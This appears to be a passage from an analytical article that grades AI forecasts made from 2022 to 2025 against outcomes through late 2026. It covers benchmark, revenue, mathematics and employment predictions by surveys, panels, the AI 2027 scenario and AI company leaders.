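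Ajeya Cotra, who came third of the 421, made the same pattern of errors. She reports on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmark scores and too low for revenue, which she put at about $17 billion. She points out that the usual belief is the opposite, that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be.

Her forecasts for 2026 are nearly due. She expected the three companies' annualised revenue to reach $110 billion in December, with an 80% chance that it would be above $60 billion. She also thought AI probably still wouldn't be able to write a paper from scratch that was good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. OpenAI's results of October 2026 proved that wrong. Writing such a paper was one of five tasks she expected to remain out of reach, and she had said she expected to be wrong about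 one of them.

### LEAP's first forecasts

Todd, who joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in August 2025, has compared some of the panel's early forecasts with what happened. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was 94%. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average panellist's forecast, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

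The panel also underestimated revenue. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of the year may have been too high.

For the question most relevant to office work, panellists forecast how much of people's work AI would assist with by the end of 2025. Most said about 4%, and the actual figure was 5.7%. AI assisted with over 40% more work than they expected, but the difference is less than two hours in every hundred worked. Assistance with an hour of work can range from correcting a comma to writing a whole report.

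*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a median expert forecast of 18% of work hours for 2030. Reaching that from 5.7% requires growth of only about 26% a year, so AI could easily pass 18% before 2030 if its use keeps spreading at anything like the recent pace.

### The mathematical problem expected in 2054

The biggest miss is in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Todd reports that in December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one of those problems in September 2026.

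In the 2023 round, the researchers expected to wait 27 years, until 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Their 2024 date on this question was four years later, although AI Impacts described the 2024 results as showing advanced AI "sooner than we thought".

Other forecasters came closer but were still far off. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people gave a median date of December 2035 in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024). LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did foresee the breakthroughs, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

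On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of open problems, in 372 papers by Aaronson's count (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026). The mathematician Tim Santens said he had previously considered one of these results "complete science fiction" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026). Brune and van Erven expect people to remember 2026 as the year mathematics changed (*AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, 2026).

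A median date of 2054 doesn't rule out early success. A researcher who sees an even chance of the event happening within 30 years, and thinks it equally likely in each year until it does, is giving it about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. Forecasters should expect a 4% event to happen now and then. Mathematics was also one of dozens of tasks in ESPAI, and people would not have singled it out if AI had stalled on it and advanced quickly on a different task, such as folding laundry.

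Still, it is hard to explain by chance alone why something forecast to take 30 years took less than two. Todd thinks he went wrong by expecting a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and producing new insights. Many of the AI researchers may have assumed the same.

A question's wording can also keep it open long after most people would call it settled. The Metaculus question requires the AI to be "operating independently" and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge's proof might not meet the first condition, and peer review can take years. ESPAI forecasts concern only when a task will become feasible, so they should be compared with September 2026 or, if anything, an earlier date.

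### AI 2027, graded by its authors

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) put numbers in their *AI 2027* scenario so that people could check it, and they have done much of the checking themselves. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the speed of real events with the speed in the scenario. If the scenario allows two months for a change that takes four, the pace is 50%.

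In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. Their results for particular predictions vary a great deal:

- The best score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had 85%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, and the scenario had valuations at that level in June.
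- METR's time horizon at 80% success grew at 66% of the pace on the chart they published, or 104% of the pace in the model behind it.

The time-horizon forecast has two grades because the chart contained an error. The slower curve is a better test of the model, but readers in April 2025 saw the faster one, so 66% is the fairer grade for the published forecast.

The overall figure also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They considered this a worse indicator and led with the lower figure, which is somewhat reassuring given that they were grading their own forecasts. The bigger problem is that they graded some predictions against their own estimates. For example, they graded the speed-up of programmers as behind schedule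 mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025.

A preliminary analysis in July raised the overall pace to 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. *AI 2027* has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during the calendar year 2027. If everything simply happens more slowly, counting from publication in April 2025, that year of the scenario moves as follows:

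| Pace | AI automates all coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the true dates would be later than those in the bottom row, because they expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly. The table's dates also depend on the scenario having the order of events right. The predictions for 2025 and 2026 can't be used to test that, since they mostly continue existing trends, and the scenario's extraordinary events all happen in 2027.

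Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their descriptions. *AI 2027* said that in mid-2025 companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants, that few people would use them, and that specialised coding agents would matter much more. They count this as correct, which seems right.

### What company leaders said

Todd found that AI company leaders were too optimistic, but "only a little". He suggests that anyone who expected their six-month forecasts to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well. Three of the best-known claims have reached a deadline.

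In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year, although programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. He didn't say whose code he meant. At his own company, Anthropic, AI has reached 90%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that, as of November 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of the code the company merged. That date is after Amodei's September 2025 deadline, but Anthropic may have passed 90% well before it published the figure. If Amodei meant everyone's code, he was wrong. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, only about half of the professional developers used AI tools every day.

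Writing nine-tenths of the code is also much less than doing nine-tenths of the job. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each day of human work. A researcher who has agents write six versions of a program and throws five away would raise that ratio without finishing anything sooner.

Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Firms did start paying for agents, and Claude Code was bringing in over $500 million a year by September. Altman said only that the change might happen, so he wasn't plainly wrong, but there is no good evidence that agents changed the output of companies in general in 2025. Even the firms in Chen and Stratton's study, which adopted coding agents, didn't complete significantly more work.

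Elon Musk said in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. That did not happen, and he moved the date to 2026, which ends in a few weeks. Today's models have proved theorems that no one had been able to prove, but none of the models Epoch AI tested in November could do any of its office tasks to an employee's standard.

| Leader | Claim | Deadline | Result |
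|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | True at Anthropic by November 2026, false for all code at the deadline |
| Amodei | AI writes essentially all code | March 2026 | False for all code; Anthropic reports "more than 90%" of its own |
| Altman | Agents may join the workforce | December 2025 | Partly true |
| Altman | Agents may change companies' output | December 2025 | No good evidence |
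| Musk | AI smarter than any human | December 2025 | False |

Amodei's first claim roughly fits Todd's rule, at least for Anthropic. But if the rule means that developments take up to three times as long as leaders forecast, it allows much longer delays for long forecasts than for short ones. Six months could become a year and a half, which an employer can manage. The 18 months that Mustafa Suleyman gave in February 2026 for automating most professional computer tasks could become four and a half years, until August 2030.

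Anthropic's official forecast is the next to come due. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research put the chance of this at around 6%, using its own more precise definition. Redwood gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but wished the company had also predicted intermediate steps. Without them, outsiders had little to check until shortly before the deadline.

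### The job forecasts of 2023

Two studies from March 2023 shaped much of the public discussion of AI and jobs, and neither predicted how many people would lose theirs.

Acemoglu took his figure for exposed tasks from the work of Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes. They estimated that 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19% at least half. They said they were not predicting how quickly firms would adopt AI, so low unemployment in 2026 is not evidence against their estimates.

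The exposure figures can be checked against the time people actually save. An accountant whose exposed tasks fill half her day should be able to save at least a quarter of it. The Danish chatbot users Humlum and Vestergaard studied in 2023 and 2024, all in exposed occupations, saved only about 3% of their working time. They were using AI for only some of what it could do, and much of the software that Eloundou and colleagues had in mind did not exist yet. Even so, a firm that had planned its 2024 budget on the exposure figures would have expected much larger savings than it got.

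The scores have been more useful for comparing occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used them to group the occupations in their payroll data by exposure, and found that young people's employment fell in the more exposed groups and grew in the others. If AI is the cause, Eloundou and colleagues were right about where its effects would appear first, though they could not have known that the effects would fall mainly on people in their early twenties.

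In the other study, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide were exposed to automation. People often repeat this as a forecast that 300 million jobs would be lost. For the US, Briggs and Kodnani estimated that AI might substitute for 7% of jobs and assist people in 63%, with the other 30% unaffected. They also thought that widespread adoption could raise annual productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for ten years.

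Compounded over the decade, the Goldman Sachs forecast amounts to a gain of about 16%, roughly 24 times Acemoglu's 0.66%. One of the two estimates must be badly wrong, but it is too early to say which. The decade in the Goldman Sachs forecast begins only once adoption is widespread, and Acemoglu's gain comes to less than 0.07% a year, which is too small to detect in national statistics.

Near-term forecasts about jobs are rare, and the best of them were cautious. Todd says that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and they were right. That kind of forecast was also easier to get right, because it amounts to the "no change" rule that the tournament's participants couldn't beat.

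Forecasts of visible disruption were less accurate. In AI Digest's survey, the median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. Some respondents who gave much higher figures expected AI's effects on the job market to alarm the public. *AI 2027* came closer with its narrower prediction that the market for junior programmers would be in turmoil by late 2026.

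### Did almost everyone expect too little?

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the 18 months to October 2026. He gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that the pace would settle about halfway between the old and the new, but it stayed at the new one. He also misread low scores. On a benchmark where AI's score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a test that looks hopeless can be mostly solved a few doublings later.

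His conclusion holds better for revenue than for capability:

| Forecasters | Capability | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and superforecasters, 2022 | Too low | – |
| AI Digest's respondents, end of 2024 | About right or too low | Too low |
| Cotra, December 2024 | Slightly too high | Too low |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Too high | Slightly too low |
| LEAP's panel, 2025 | Too low | Too low |
| Company leaders, 2024–2025 | Too high | – |

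Some groups of forecasters underestimated AI's abilities, but others didn't. Bullish readers of an AI newsletter predicted benchmark results fairly well, and the most bullish forecasters expected too much. But the forecasters in the first and fifth rows are the kind of people governments are most likely to consult, so Todd's point matters more in practice than a count of rows would suggest.

The timing of his review also favours his conclusion. The forecast of 2054 for the mathematical problem has already proved far too late, because AI solved it in 2026. If another forecaster said 2040 for some task and AI manages it only in 2060, that error won't be visible until 2040. So any distant forecast that has already proved wrong must have been too late. The opposite happens with very early forecasts, such as Musk's. The fairest questions are about a number on a fixed day, as AI Digest's were,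 and their results are more mixed than those in mathematics.

Easily scored questions probably also make AI look more capable than it is. A forecasting question needs an indisputable answer, such as a benchmark score. Reinforcement learning does too, so the tasks that are easiest to forecast are often those that AI companies can most easily train for. Epoch AI makes the related point that RE-Bench's tasks are much tidier than real AI research, which involves parallel projects and millions of lines of code. One exception to the pattern is SWE-Bench Verified. Companies optimised heavily for it, but it was the only benchmark in the survey on which AI fell well short of the forecast.

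Cotra tried to write questions that were closer to ordinary work. She predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would probably be able to organise a birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations and the cake, but not a wedding for 100 with caterers, a budget and a seating plan. Because these tasks are expensive to test, she plans to rely, where necessary, on the judgement of friends who know the models well.

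Revenue doesn't have this weakness, because customers pay for AI they find useful, or at least hope will be useful. It is the best evidence that forecasters underestimated more than just exam results. But it measures what firms spend on AI, and is weak evidence of how much work the AI finishes or whose job it does.

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who collected his own set of AI forecasts, found that people who expected fast progress and people who expected slow progress were both overconfident. The record since 2022 has many examples of each, including the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Mathematical Olympiad and Musk's certainty in 2025 that digital superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2026. Overconfidence is a different fault from expecting too little progress, and moving every date earlier wouldn't fix it. A forecaster with a median of 2050 and a narrow range could switch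 to 2030 with an equally narrow range and be just as likely to be wrong.

There is little sign so far that the people who did best on these short-term questions also have the best long-term forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no consistent link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about the dangers of the coming century. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate overall as people who expected it later. Both groups may forecast benchmarks well and still disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil has argued for dates decades away, and Eli Lifland for much earlier ones. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how far they think a model's benchmark score indicates that it can do the rest of the job.
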